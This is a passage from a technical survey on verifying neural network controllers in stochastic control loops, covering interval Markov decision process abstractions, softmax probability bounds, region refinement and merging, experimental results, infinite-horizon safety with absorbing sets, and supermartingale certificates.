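The model assumes that the plant is deterministic and that actuators never fail, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Write π(a | x) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x. Outside the failure set, the probability of failing within k steps is then

p_k(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · p_{k−1}(f(x, a)).

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) consists of

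- a finite set of states, some of them initial states and some failure states;
- one or more choices in each state;
- an interval [L, U] for each choice and each possible next state, which contains the probability of moving to that state.

An IMDP leaves the choice in each state open, as an ordinary MDP does, but it also leaves the exact transition probabilities open, as long as each lies in its interval and they sum to 1.

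To build an IMDP from the closed loop, the verifier uses regions of the state space as abstract states. It divides each region A into parts A₁, A₂, ..., which become the choices available in A. For every part A_j and action a, it computes bounds on π(a | x) that hold for every x in A_j, and a region f̂(A_j, a) that contains every state a can lead to from A_j. That region becomes the next abstract state, and the bounds on π(a | x) become the interval on the transition. If two actions lead from A_j to the same abstract state, the verifier adds their bounds, so [0.2, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.4] give [0.3, 0.7].

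The regions are template polyhedra, and a MILP computes the next ones much as in the 2021 method. But here the template has to bound every state variable, because the verifier must be able to cut a region in any template direction. Every network input therefore has a finite range, so a sound value of M always exists, which avoids the problem with the earlier cart-pole proofs.

### One step of robust value iteration

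Write V_k(A) for the highest failure probability that the IMDP allows from region A with k steps left. It is 1 if A touches the failure set. Otherwise V₀(A) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

V_k(A) = max over parts A_j, max over permitted probabilities q, of Σ_{A′} q(A′) · V_{k−1}(A′).

The formula takes two maxima, so Bacci and Parker mark the result "max max". Robust value iteration computes V₁ through V_k. A simple rule solves the inner maximisation.

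Suppose one part of a region has three possible next states:

| Next state | Probability interval | Value with one step fewer | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.05–0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1–0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.5–0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The rule first gives every next state its lower bound. These add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. Failure has the highest value, so it receives as much as its interval allows, 0.15. The remaining 0.2 goes to B, which stays below its limit of 0.4, and A keeps its lower bound of 0.5. The value of this part is

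0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.34.

No other permitted probabilities give a larger sum, because moving probability from a higher-value next state to a lower-value one can only reduce it. If the same region has another part with value 0.25, the region's value is still 0.34.

### Why the value is an upper bound

The main theorem states that the IMDP never underestimates the true failure probability.

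**Claim.** If x lies in A, then p_k(x) ≤ V_k(A).

*Proof.* The base case of the induction on k is the same as for MOSAIC, so we only need a new argument for the step from k − 1 to k when the region does not intersect the failure set.

In that step, x lies in some part A_j. Each next state f(x, a) lies in f̂(A_j, a), so by the induction hypothesis

p_k(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · p_{k−1}(f(x, a)) ≤ Σ_a π(a | x) · V_{k−1}(f̂(A_j, a)).

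The policy's true probabilities at x lie in the intervals for A_j and sum to 1, so they are one of the permitted assignments. The right-hand side is therefore at most V_k(A), which is the maximum over all parts and all permitted assignments. ∎

The appendix of Bacci and Parker uses a different argument, which has a gap. It sets every transition probability to the upper bound of its interval at once. In the example these bounds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which sum to 1.5, so no permitted assignment uses all three. With them, the argument only shows that the true probability is at most 0.41, not 0.34. Using the policy's own probabilities instead closes the gap, so the theorem still holds.

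Choosing the most favourable probabilities instead of the worst ones gives 0.165 in the example. Bacci and Parker note that this lower value is not necessarily a lower bound on the true failure probability. One reason is that the IMDP counts a whole region as failed even when only a corner of it touches the failure set. They suggest the lower value could still help decide which regions to refine.

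### From logits to probabilities

The network has one output neuron per action. The outputs z₁, z₂, ... are known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a_j | x) = e^{z_j} / (e^{z₁} + e^{z₂} + ...).

A MILP cannot contain exponentials, so the verifier bounds the logits instead. For each action, it solves one MILP for the logit's maximum over the region and one for its minimum, using the big-M encoding. A policy with three actions needs six MILPs per region.

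An action's probability rises with its own logit and falls as the other logits rise. Its upper bound therefore combines its own highest logit with the lowest logits of the other actions, and its lower bound does the reverse. Suppose the first action's logit lies in [1, 2] and the second's in [0, 1]. The first action's probability is then between

e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.50 and e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88.

Bacci's thesis and the preprint by Bacci and Parker both give a different formula for the upper bound, with 1 − x where the sound formula has another action's lowest logit x. In the example, this replaces 0 with 1 and gives an upper bound of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73. That is too low, because in a state with logits 2 and 0 the policy would choose the first action with probability 0.88.

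It is probably a misprint. Applying the same pattern to the lower bounds gives both actions a probability of exactly 0.73, which is impossible because the two must sum to 1. Software that used the printed formula would often have produced intervals that no policy could satisfy. Readers can check the published code. If the software used the printed formula, the nonzero bounds in the experiments below could be too low.

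Even the correct formula can give loose bounds, because it treats the logits as independent. If the first logit is always exactly 1 higher than the second, the first action has a probability of 0.73 in every state, but the logits' ranges still give an interval from 0.50 to 0.88. With two actions, a verifier could avoid this by bounding the difference z₁ − z₂, which alone determines both probabilities. The difference is linear in the network's outputs, so two MILPs could bound it directly, instead of the four needed to bound each logit separately.

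### Deciding where to cut

If the policy behaves very differently across a region's states, the intervals can be as wide as [0, 1] and the IMDP gives a useless bound. Bacci and Parker therefore keep splitting a region until its spread, the width of the widest interval over all actions, is at most a threshold φ. In the corridor, the box from 0 to 2 m has a spread of 0.6, and cutting it at 1 m leaves two parts with a spread of 0.3 each. With φ = 0.33, the verifier would stop there.

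Computing the spread exactly requires solving several MILPs, so the verifier first runs the network on 1,000 randomly chosen states in the region. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than φ, the true spread does too, and the verifier splits the region without solving any MILPs. Otherwise, it solves them to check whether the true spread exceeds φ. The sampling does not affect soundness because the verifier never accepts a region from samples alone.

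The samples also determine where to cut. For each template direction, the verifier sorts the sampled states along that direction and tries every position for the cut. It labels states before the cut Y = 1 and states after it Y = 0, and compares these labels with the probability p of the chosen action at each state. The measure is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the m samples:

H = −(1/m) Σ [Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)].

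The cost is low when the action is likely before the cut and unlikely after it. Suppose four sampled states in a row have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The cost is 0.57 for a cut after the first state, 0.23 after the second and 0.44 after the third, so the best cut is after the second. The verifier compares the best cuts in all directions and uses the one with the lowest cost. If the probabilities rise along a direction, the opposite direction gives the right cut, and boxes and octagons include both directions.

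The raw formula fails when all the probabilities are on the same side of one half. For 0.9, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.6, labelling every state 1 minimises the formula, so there is no cut. Bacci therefore first rescales the sampled probabilities to run from 0 to 1. These four become 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0, and the best cut is again in the middle. He also gives more weight to rare probabilities, so that a large group of similar states does not determine the cut alone. A minimum slice width prevents the verifier from cutting off many very thin regions.

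The threshold φ limits the uncertainty about one action at one step, but not about a whole run, where it can grow with each step. If an action has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 at each of two steps, the probability of taking it both times is between 0.64 and 0.81, so the range grows from 0.1 to 0.17. In the worst case, the range grows by almost φ at every step, so long horizons need a small φ. Bacci's thesis wrongly claims that if the range stays below φ at every step, the probability of a k-step path has a range below φᵏ, which would shrink the range in the two-step example to 0.01.

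A smaller φ requires more regions. In a test on a bell-shaped probability function, partitioning with octagons produced 111 regions at φ = 0.3 and 573 at φ = 0.1.

### Merging regions

Softmax gives every action a positive probability in every state, so the verifier has to follow all actions from every part. Bacci and Parker slow the resulting growth in the number of regions with a containment check. If a new region lies entirely inside one already visited, the verifier directs the transition to the old region and discards the new one.

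Merging a new region into an old one that contains it is sound, because the old region's bound applies to every state in it. But that bound may be much too high for the new region. Suppose the new region covers gaps of 4 to 5 m between two cars, and the verifier merges it into a region that covers gaps of 0 to 6 m. The old region touches the failure set, so the new region's bound on the failure probability becomes 1.

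### The experiments

The researchers tested the method on the bouncing ball, adaptive cruise control and an inverted pendulum. They used the same training algorithm and network sizes as in the 2021 experiments. The pendulum policy can push left, push right or do nothing. The pendulum's angle and angular velocity both start between −0.05 and 0.05.

Each run had a three-hour limit on a four-core computer. The horizons were 20 steps for the ball, 7 for cruise control and 6 for the pendulum, which were typically the longest that finished in time. In the table, "custom" means a template whose directions follow the policy's decision boundaries, "bound" is the upper bound on the failure probability, and "states" is the size of the IMDP.

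| Task | Shape | φ | Bound, merging | States | Minutes | Bound, no merging | States | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small start | Box | 0.1 | 0 | 411 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Ball, small start | Octagon | 0.1 | 0 | 484 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Ball, large start | Box | 0.1 | 0.63 | 7,796 | 30 | 0.006 | 23,337 | 91 |
| Ball, large start | Octagon | 0.1 | 0 | 6,273 | 33 | 0 | 16,837 | 111 |
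| Cruise control | Box | 0.33 | 0.084 | 10,702 | 85 | 0.040 | 24,184 | 176 |
| Cruise control | Octagon | 0.33 | 0.078 | 6,394 | 60 | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 |
| Cruise control | Custom | 0.33 | 0.47 | 9,234 | 70 | 0.038 | 14,626 | 113 |
| Cruise control | Box | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3,776 | 29 | 0.17 | 8,395 | 64 |
| Cruise control | Octagon | 0.5 | 0.12 | 3,063 | 30 | 0.12 | 5,895 | 52 |
| Cruise control | Custom | 0.5 | 0.53 | 4,045 | 34 | 0.16 | 6,178 | 48 |
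| Pendulum | Box | 0.5 | 0.057 | 14,726 | 71 | 0.057 | 16,695 | 69 |

The bouncing ball starts 5 to 9 m above the ground. Its initial velocity is between −0.1 and 0 m/s for the small starting region and between −1 and 1 m/s for the large one. Octagons gave a bound of 0 for both regions.

That result shows little about the controller. A random policy takes every sequence of actions with positive probability, so a failure probability of 0 means that no sequence of actions leads to failure within 20 steps. Any other controller with the same actions would also be safe for those 20 steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 experiments, 20 steps last only 2 seconds. A ball dropped from 5 m takes about a second to land and then rebounds at around 9 m/s, so it is still in the air when the 2 seconds end.

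The zero bounds would hold even if the software used the misprinted softmax formula, because they depend only on which regions the loop can reach. They also show that the bound of 0.63 for boxes with merging comes entirely from the abstraction.

For cruise control, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 tightened the bound in every configuration but roughly doubled or tripled the size of the IMDP. Octagons gave bounds at least as tight as boxes did, and used fewer states. If all 12 runs verified the same controller and the bound of 0.031 is sound, the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times too high.

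Seven steps is a very short horizon. The gap between the cars starts between 3 and 10 m, and the controlled car drives at 26 to 32 m/s behind a lead car at a constant 28 m/s. In the worst case, the gap starts at 3 m and initially closes at 4 m/s. Again assuming steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that accelerates at every step closes about 3.05 m in seven steps, just enough to crash. A car that brakes at every step still closes 3 m in 0.84 seconds, so it crashes by the ninth step whatever the controller does. A failure probability of at most 0.031 over seven steps therefore doesn't rule out certain failure by the ninth.

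**Pendulum.** The bound was 0.057 with or without merging, because the regions were small enough that merging did not loosen it. Bacci and Parker say that merging reduced the running time here, but their table gives 71 minutes with merging and 69 without. Bacci's thesis reports that boxes timed out at seven steps and octagons at six.

Building the IMDP took much longer than solving it in these experiments. Bacci estimates that the MILPs took orders of magnitude longer than computing the looser network bounds in MOSAIC, though he cautions that the two methods are only remotely comparable.

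### Why custom templates did worse

The custom templates were meant to reduce the number of regions. The policy's decision boundary in cruise control is slanted, so boxes fit it poorly. In one sample region, the verifier needed 450 boxes or 334 octagons to bring the spread below the threshold, but only 25 polyhedra with a custom template.

The saving did not carry over to the full calculation. With merging and φ = 0.33, the custom template gave a larger IMDP than octagons did, and a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.078 for octagons.

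Bacci attributes this to the size of the regions. A custom template can cover a large area with one region if the policy behaves similarly throughout it. Later regions often fall inside this large region, and the containment check merges them into it. If the large region touches the failure set anywhere, every region merged into it gets a failure probability of 1, and the error propagates back to the initial states.

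The results without merging support this explanation. At φ = 0.33, the custom template gave a bound of 0.038 without merging, close to the octagons' 0.031, and finished in 113 minutes instead of 152, so large regions alone raised the bound only slightly. Boxes had the same problem with the bouncing ball, where merging raised the bound from 0.006 to 0.63.

Refinement did not break up the large regions because it depends only on the policy's probabilities. A region where the car accelerates with probability 0.7 throughout has a spread of zero, even if the car is safe in half of it and about to crash in the other half. Lowering φ eventually splits most such regions, but it also splits many that don't need splitting. Bacci proposes also refining regions according to their failure probabilities and using sampled trajectories to decide where to cut. He also suggests removing partial overlaps between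 regions, which the containment check ignores.

### Exact Markov chains for discrete models

The intervals are necessary because a region contains infinitely many states with different action probabilities. If the plant has finitely many states, a verifier can treat each state separately and use exact probabilities. Gross and Spieker's method, which the previous section compared with MOSAIC, does this.

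From each reachable state, the method follows every action that the policy takes with positive probability. If the plant is also random, the method multiplies the probability of the action by the probability of the resulting transition. For example, suppose the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to state C with probability 0.8. Moving up then contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of reaching B next, and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the probability of reaching C.

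Once the method has done this for every reachable state, the result is a Markov chain, with no choices left and a single probability for each transition. The program Storm can then calculate the failure probability itself, whereas an IMDP gives only an upper bound. The calculation needs no time horizon because the chain is finite.

The size of the chain limits the method. For a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, the chain had 496 states, took 11 seconds to build and check, and gave a 0.7 probability of reaching the other side. For the climbing game, the chain had 40,960 states and took 22 minutes, almost all spent building it. Always taking the most probable action reduced this to 8,192 states and about two and a half minutes, but gave a misleading collision probability of 0.

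Plants with continuous states still need the IMDP, but its bounds could be tighter if the controller were trained differently. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the network's probabilistic output as a source of difficulty and combines verification with abstract training. If a random policy takes only the cell containing the state as input, as Trainify's controllers do, its action probabilities are the same throughout the cell. The probability intervals then shrink to single numbers, and an ordinary MDP is enough.

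## Can interval Markov decision processes bound failure over unlimited time?

The IMDP bounds in the previous section cover at most 20 steps, because Bacci and Parker build the model by following the closed loop for only k steps. An IMDP can also bound the probability of failure over unlimited time, but the bound is below 1 only if the loop can reach a region that it never leaves. Otherwise, even a failure probability of 0.001 per step makes eventual failure certain.

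Suppose that at each step a loop stays where it is with probability 0.9, enters a permanently safe region with probability 0.09, and fails with probability 0.01. It fails at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ × 0.01, and these probabilities add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the loop enters the safe region with probability s per step and fails with probability f, the total is

f/(f + s).

With s = 0, the total is 1 for every positive f.

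### Why a safe run needs an absorbing set

A set is absorbing if a random process inside it stays inside with probability 1 at every step. In *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, Tkachev and Abate (2012) proved a theorem for safe sets that are closed and bounded, when the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. If such a set has no absorbing subset, the probability of staying in it forever is zero from every state. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the result to processes with a choice of actions.

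The proof also bounds how fast the survival probability falls. Without an absorbing subset, there is some number of steps m and some ρ below 1 such that the process survives m steps with probability at most ρ, wherever it starts. It then survives n steps with probability at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.99, for example, the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

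Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, connect this to the invariant sets of earlier sections. They assume that the disturbances come from a closed, bounded set and that no part of that set has probability zero. Some state then has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a set that is invariant under every possible disturbance. So even a guarantee of a 50% chance of never failing requires such an invariant set.

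The theorem implies that the softmax policies of the previous section are certain to fail on the pendulum over unlimited time, however well they are trained. These policies never rule out an action, so an absorbing set has to be invariant under every action. The pendulum has no such set, because holding the wrong push for long enough topples the pole from any state. An IMDP bound of 1 would therefore be correct.

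A bound over a long finite horizon can be more informative for such a policy. If each push is wrong with probability 0.001 and ten wrong pushes in a row topple the pole, any given run of ten steps is fatal with probability 10⁻³⁰. This failure has probability 1 over unlimited time, but at most about 10⁻²¹ within a billion steps.

### How a small abstraction error becomes certain failure

In the opening example, suppose the verifier can show only that the loop fails with a probability between 0.009 and 0.011 and enters the safe region with a probability between 0.08 and 0.1. The worst case combines the highest failure probability with the lowest probability of entering the safe region:

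0.011/(0.011 + 0.08) = 0.12.

The uncertainty raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.12, but the bound doesn't keep growing with time, because the loop soon leaves the uncertain region. Older methods replace each interval with a single estimate and add an error for every step. Tkachev and Abate describe error bounds that grow in proportion to the horizon. With an error of 0.001 per step, the total error reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, so the bound is uninformative from then on.

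Intervals can also give a useless bound for a perfectly safe loop. Suppose that, from some region, the verifier's box of possible next states slightly overlaps the failure set. The verifier can then only bound the probability of failing on the next step between 0 and 0.001. If the loop can return to that region at every step, the worst case uses 0.001 each time, so the upper bound on failure within k steps is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. This approaches 1 as k grows, although the true probability is 0.

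The same interval adds little to the failure bound in a region that the loop soon leaves permanently. If the loop enters a safe region with probability at least 0.09 per step, the bound is 0.001/0.091, or about 0.011. But if the spurious interval belongs to the safe region, that region is no longer absorbing in the model and the bound is 1 again. The verifier must therefore prove that the probability of leaving the safe region is exactly zero, not just that it has a very small upper bound.

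Tkachev and Abate show that this sensitivity does not depend on intervals. They take a process with an absorbing safe set and add, at every step, a jump with probability δ that may land outside the safe set. The one-step probabilities change by at most 2δ, but however small δ is, the probability of staying safe forever falls from 1 to 0 for states in the absorbing set.

Models built from data have a similar problem. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attributes probability intervals that start at zero to overapproximation, which can enlarge the reachable sets enough to include transitions that never occurred in the samples. Failures can also be spurious when the lower bound is positive. In Bacci and Parker's model, a transition with a probability of at least 0.3 may lead to a region that counts as failed because one corner touches the failure set.

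Value iteration can underestimate the long-run failure probability if it stops too early, because it starts from a horizon of zero and adds one step at a time, approaching the long-run value from below. Suppose the worst-case failure probability is 10⁻⁷ per step, with no safe region, and the solver stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶. It stops after one step and reports 10⁻⁷, although the true long-run probability is 1.

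A sound check is to propose a value for every abstract state, with 1 for failure, and confirm that one more step of the worst-case calculation raises none of them. By induction, no later step can raise them either, so the proposed values are upper bounds for every horizon. In the opening example, the proposed values are 0.1 for the starting state, 0 for the safe region and 1 for failure. One more step gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1 for the starting state, which confirms the bound.

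### Fixed partitions

Bounding failure over unlimited time requires a finite model. Bacci and Parker's containment check could produce one if every new region eventually fell inside an existing one. The value computed for each finite horizon would still be an upper bound on the probability of failure within that horizon, and the limit of these values would be an upper bound over unlimited time. But merging regions loosened several of Bacci and Parker's bounds even over seven steps.

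A more common approach divides the state space into cells before the calculation starts, as in the non-random graphs of cells, and puts a probability interval on each edge. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, developed this approach for plants with random noise. Once the controller is fixed, the plant has only one possible behaviour in each state, and the result is an interval Markov chain, which is an IMDP with no choices. If an outside controller can switch between several behaviours, each behaviour becomes a choice.

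The method can check unbounded properties, such as whether the system has at least a 0.95 probability of eventually reaching a goal without first visiting a bad state. It computes lower and upper bounds on that probability for each cell. A cell with bounds of 0.96 and 0.99 satisfies the requirement, one with 0.90 and 0.97 may satisfy it, and one with 0.5 and 0.9 violates it. The method then refines the abstraction by splitting the cells with the widest bounds. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) extends interval Markov chains to further properties of infinite runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again.

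Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, show how to compute the intervals for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. Let T(Q′ | x) be the probability that the next state lies in cell Q′ when the current state is x. The interval for a transition from Q to Q′ runs from the smallest to the largest value of T(Q′ | x) over all x in Q. They first change coordinates so that the noise in each coordinate is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. If y is the next state without noise and Q′ is a box with sides from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

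T(Q′ | x) = ∏ᵢ [Φ(uᵢ − yᵢ) − Φ(lᵢ − yᵢ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

For example, suppose the lane-keeping vehicle moves from x to x/2 plus Gaussian wind with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the walls are 2 m from the centre. Without wind, a vehicle in the cell from 0 to 1 m would move to a position y between 0 and 0.5 m. With wind, the probability that it is still in the cell after one step is lowest for y = 0, at 0.477, and highest for y = 0.5, at 0.683, so the interval for the transition from this cell to itself is [0.477, 0.683].

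With a neural controller, a network verifier bounds y, the noise-free next state, over the cell, and the rest of the calculation uses those bounds. If the verifier can only show that the steering is within 0.1 m of −x/2, then y lies between −0.1 and 0.6 m. The interval widens to [0.407, 0.683], and the upper bound on the probability of passing a wall in one step rises from 0.0014 to 0.0026. A neural network that models the plant is handled in the same way. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti on synthesising controllers for such models.

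Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the wind can push the vehicle past a wall from any position. The probability of this is 0.00006 per step at the centre of the lane and higher everywhere else. The vehicle is therefore certain to fail eventually, after fewer than 16,000 steps on average, and a finer partition cannot change this.

Cauchi and colleagues use properties over unlimited time for reaching a goal, but only over a finite time for safety. The goal can count as absorbing because the property ends once the system reaches it, but the result guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards. Lahijanian and colleagues instead draw the noise from a polyhedral set. If that set is bounded, a group of cells can be truly absorbing.

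### Size and available tools

The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and an IMDP may need an interval for every pair of cells. With 20 cells per variable, a six-variable plant has 64 million cells, and each could have 64 million outgoing transitions.

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) reduces the number of transitions by storing intervals for each coordinate separately and multiplying them. In the six-variable example, each cell needs 6 × 20 = 120 intervals for each action. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Value iteration on these models uses linear programming. The tests included neural network models of plants.

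Badings, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, stabilise a linear plant with a simple feedback controller before dividing its state space into cells. The remaining control inputs can then be smaller, which reduced the abstraction's graph by up to 90%. Cauchi and colleagues report verifying linear models with more than ten continuous variables. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) cites IntervalMDP.jl, a 2024 software package for faster value iteration.

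Many of these methods design a controller as they verify it. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) does this over an unlimited horizon and estimates its intervals from noise samples. The guarantee holds at a confidence level the user sets, and its error does not grow with time. Verifying an existing neural controller is a different task, and Bacci and Parker noted in 2022 that the earlier interval abstractions they cited did not cover neural policies.

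### Using a proved invariant set as the safe region

A verifier could establish the absorbing region without relying on the cells, by first using one of the methods for non-random loops to prove that a set is invariant under every disturbance. It could then treat the whole set as a single absorbing state with a failure probability of 0. The IMDP would only have to bound the probability of failing before the loop reaches the set. A spurious failure interval outside the set would then loosen the bound by only a limited amount, provided the loop has a positive minimum probability of reaching the set.

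None of the IMDP methods described here does this for a neural controller, though others may exist. The closest is the method of Wu and colleagues, which computes an invariant set and then bounds the probability of reaching it safely, but it uses neither an IMDP nor a neural controller.

One of their examples is simple enough to check by hand. A point in the plane must stay within distance 1 of the origin. If r is its current distance, the next distance is

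r′ = r·|0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|,

where d is a random disturbance between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1 and the distance is multiplied by 0.9 + r². This is at most 1 when r² ≤ 0.1, so the disc of radius 0.316 is invariant. It covers 10% of the safe region.

Outside the disc, an unlucky sequence of disturbances could push the point out of the safe region, but large disturbances are rare. Wu and colleagues use this rarity by looking for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe region and grows by a factor γ > 1 at each step until the point reaches the invariant set. Since h cannot exceed some maximum H before then, a point that starts with h = β must arrive within about log(H/β)/log γ steps. With H = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, it takes at most two steps.

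The growth condition need not hold for every disturbance. An optimiser chooses h so that the condition holds for a random sample of disturbances, and a statistical theorem then bounds the probability ε that a new disturbance violates it. If the point needs at most K steps to arrive, it stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The method does not require knowing the distribution of the disturbances, but it carries a small risk that the sample was misleading, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.1%. With ε = 0.03 and a degree-4 polynomial h in two variables, their formula requires 1,528 samples.

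For a point that starts at a distance of 0.45, the certified probability of staying safe forever is 0.97² ≈ 0.94. The true probability is much closer to 1, because the point enters the invariant disc at the first step unless d exceeds 0.336, which is almost five standard deviations above its mean.

Wu and colleagues tested nine systems. The table gives results for three of them, averaged over three runs, as percentages of the safe region.

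| System | Variables | Invariant set | Safe forever with probability ≥ 0.8 | Safe forever with probability ≥ 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the plane | 2 | 10% | 43% | 74% | 247 s |
| Two interacting species | 2 | 67% | 89% | 92% | 621 s |
| Their Example 9 | 6 | 6.5% | 19% | 72.5% | 519 s |

The implementation requires the plant to have polynomial equations, which excludes a ReLU controller. Extending the idea to neural controllers would require another way to check the growth condition, such as the network bounds used for IMDPs.

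Combining an invariant set with an IMDP is better suited to a deterministic controller with bounded noise or actuator faults than to a softmax policy. With MOSAIC's sticky actions, for example, the state would have to stay inside the set whether the same action is applied for one update or two.

### Supermartingale certificates

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes probabilistic safety as a generalisation of invariance and covers both finite abstractions and barrier functions. A barrier function for a random system assigns a number to every state. It plays the same role as the proposed values in the check above, but is a formula or neural network instead of a list with one entry per cell.

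Suppose a function V is never negative, is at most 1 in the initial states and is at least λ > 1 in the failure set. Suppose also that V is a supermartingale, meaning that in every state where V is at most λ, its expected value after one step is no higher than its current value. The probability that V ever reaches λ is then at most 1/λ, because otherwise the expected value of V would have to rise above its starting value. The system cannot fail without V reaching λ, so the probability of failure over unlimited time is also at most 1/λ.

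In the opening example, let V be 1 in the starting state, 0 in the safe region and λ in failure. The expected next value is 0.9 + 0.01λ, which is at most 1 if λ ≤ 10. The best bound is therefore 1/10, which is the exact failure probability. If there is no safe region and the loop fails with probability 0.001 per step, the condition becomes 0.999 + 0.001λ ≤ 1, so λ ≤ 1 and no bound below 1 is possible. A certificate does not use transitions between cells, but the loop must still have somewhere safe to end up.

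*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains neural controllers together with a stronger kind of certificate. Outside a target region, the expected value of V must fall by a fixed amount at each step. This proves that the system reaches the target without failing on the way with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, with no time limit. It guarantees safety after arrival only if the target is invariant.

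They also tighten the bound on the failure probability to γᴺ/λ if V shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 at each step and the system needs at least N steps to get from an initial state to failure. In their example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, N is 198 and the guaranteed probability of success rises from 0.99 to 0.9986. They claim that this also improves on existing barrier functions for safety without a target, but the reduction they describe sets γ to 1, which returns the bound to 1/λ.

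The experiments used a two-dimensional maze of nine rooms in which random noise disturbs every move. Training a single controller for the whole route produced no guarantee. Žikelić and colleagues then divided the route into shorter tasks, with a limit of four hours each. The certified probability was 75.1% for reaching one neighbouring room and 57.7% for reaching a room two along. Chaining tasks multiplies their guarantees, so a task certified at 72.3% followed by one at 61.5% has a combined guarantee of only 44%. These are lower bounds, and the controllers may succeed much more often.

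Finding a good V is the hard part. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it from the value function that reinforcement learning already estimates, which is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step once it reaches an absorbing goal region, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value is 10 in the region, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the result falls as the system approaches the region, as a certificate must.

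Abate and colleagues prove that this works in general for suitable rewards, including in continuous state spaces. Their certificates cover properties that hold with probability 1, so they give no bound for a controller that fails 5% of the time. They tested this only in a finite grid world, where they computed the value functions exactly. A value function learned by a neural network is only approximate, so a verifier would still have to check the conditions in every state.

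Their certificate also requires an invariant set, meaning one the process never leaves, that contains the initial states. If failure is permanent, this set cannot contain a failure state, because V would have to keep decreasing there forever without becoming negative. For plain safety, the user therefore still has to find an invariant set that excludes failure.

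## How do the approaches compare in scope and precision?

None of the methods for neural controllers can handle unbounded time, random behaviour and a large plant together. The table compares six families of methods, all of which need a plant model, an initial set and a failure set.

| | Step-by-step reachability | Template polyhedra | Invariant-set checks | Cell and predicate graphs | MOSAIC | IMDP abstraction |
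|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fixed, usually 10 to 50 steps | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Fixed, 7 steps in the tests | Fixed, up to 20 steps in the tests |
| Guarantee | No failure, and often arrival at a goal | No failure | The state never leaves the set | No failure | Upper bound on failure probability | Upper bound on failure probability |
| Plant | Nonlinear, continuous or discrete time | Linear, piecewise linear or nonlinear, discrete time | Continuous or discrete time, depending on the tool | Discrete steps, with bounded integers or a grid | Nonlinear, discrete time | Linear, piecewise linear or nonlinear, discrete time |
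| Activations | ReLU only for MILP tools, smooth ones too for others | ReLU | Depends on the network verifier | ReLU, or any if the controller reads only the cell | ReLU | ReLU with a softmax output |
| Actions | Mostly continuous | Discrete | Either | Mostly discrete | Discrete | Discrete |
| Uncertainty covered | Bounded disturbances | Bounded disturbances and sensor noise | Bounded disturbances | Several possible outcomes, without probabilities | Random actuator faults | Random policy |
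| User also supplies | Horizon, sometimes splits | Template | Candidate set, control envelope or training | Grid or, in early versions, predicates | Horizon, fault probabilities, precision limit | Horizon, template, limit φ on the spread |
| Largest plant in the tests | 12 state variables | 6 state variables | 6 state variables for Song and colleagues | Planning problems such as the 8-puzzle | 4 state variables | Two-car cruise control |
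| Largest network in the tests | About 1,000 neurons | 2 × 64 neurons | 192 neurons in *Vancomycert* | 2 × 64 neurons | 3 × 64 neurons | 2 × 64 neurons |
| What a failed proof means | Loose sets or an unsafe controller | Loose sets, no closure in time or an unsafe controller | This candidate failed, but another may work | Spurious path, real failure or timeout | Coarse boxes or a dangerous controller | Coarse or merged regions, or a dangerous controller |

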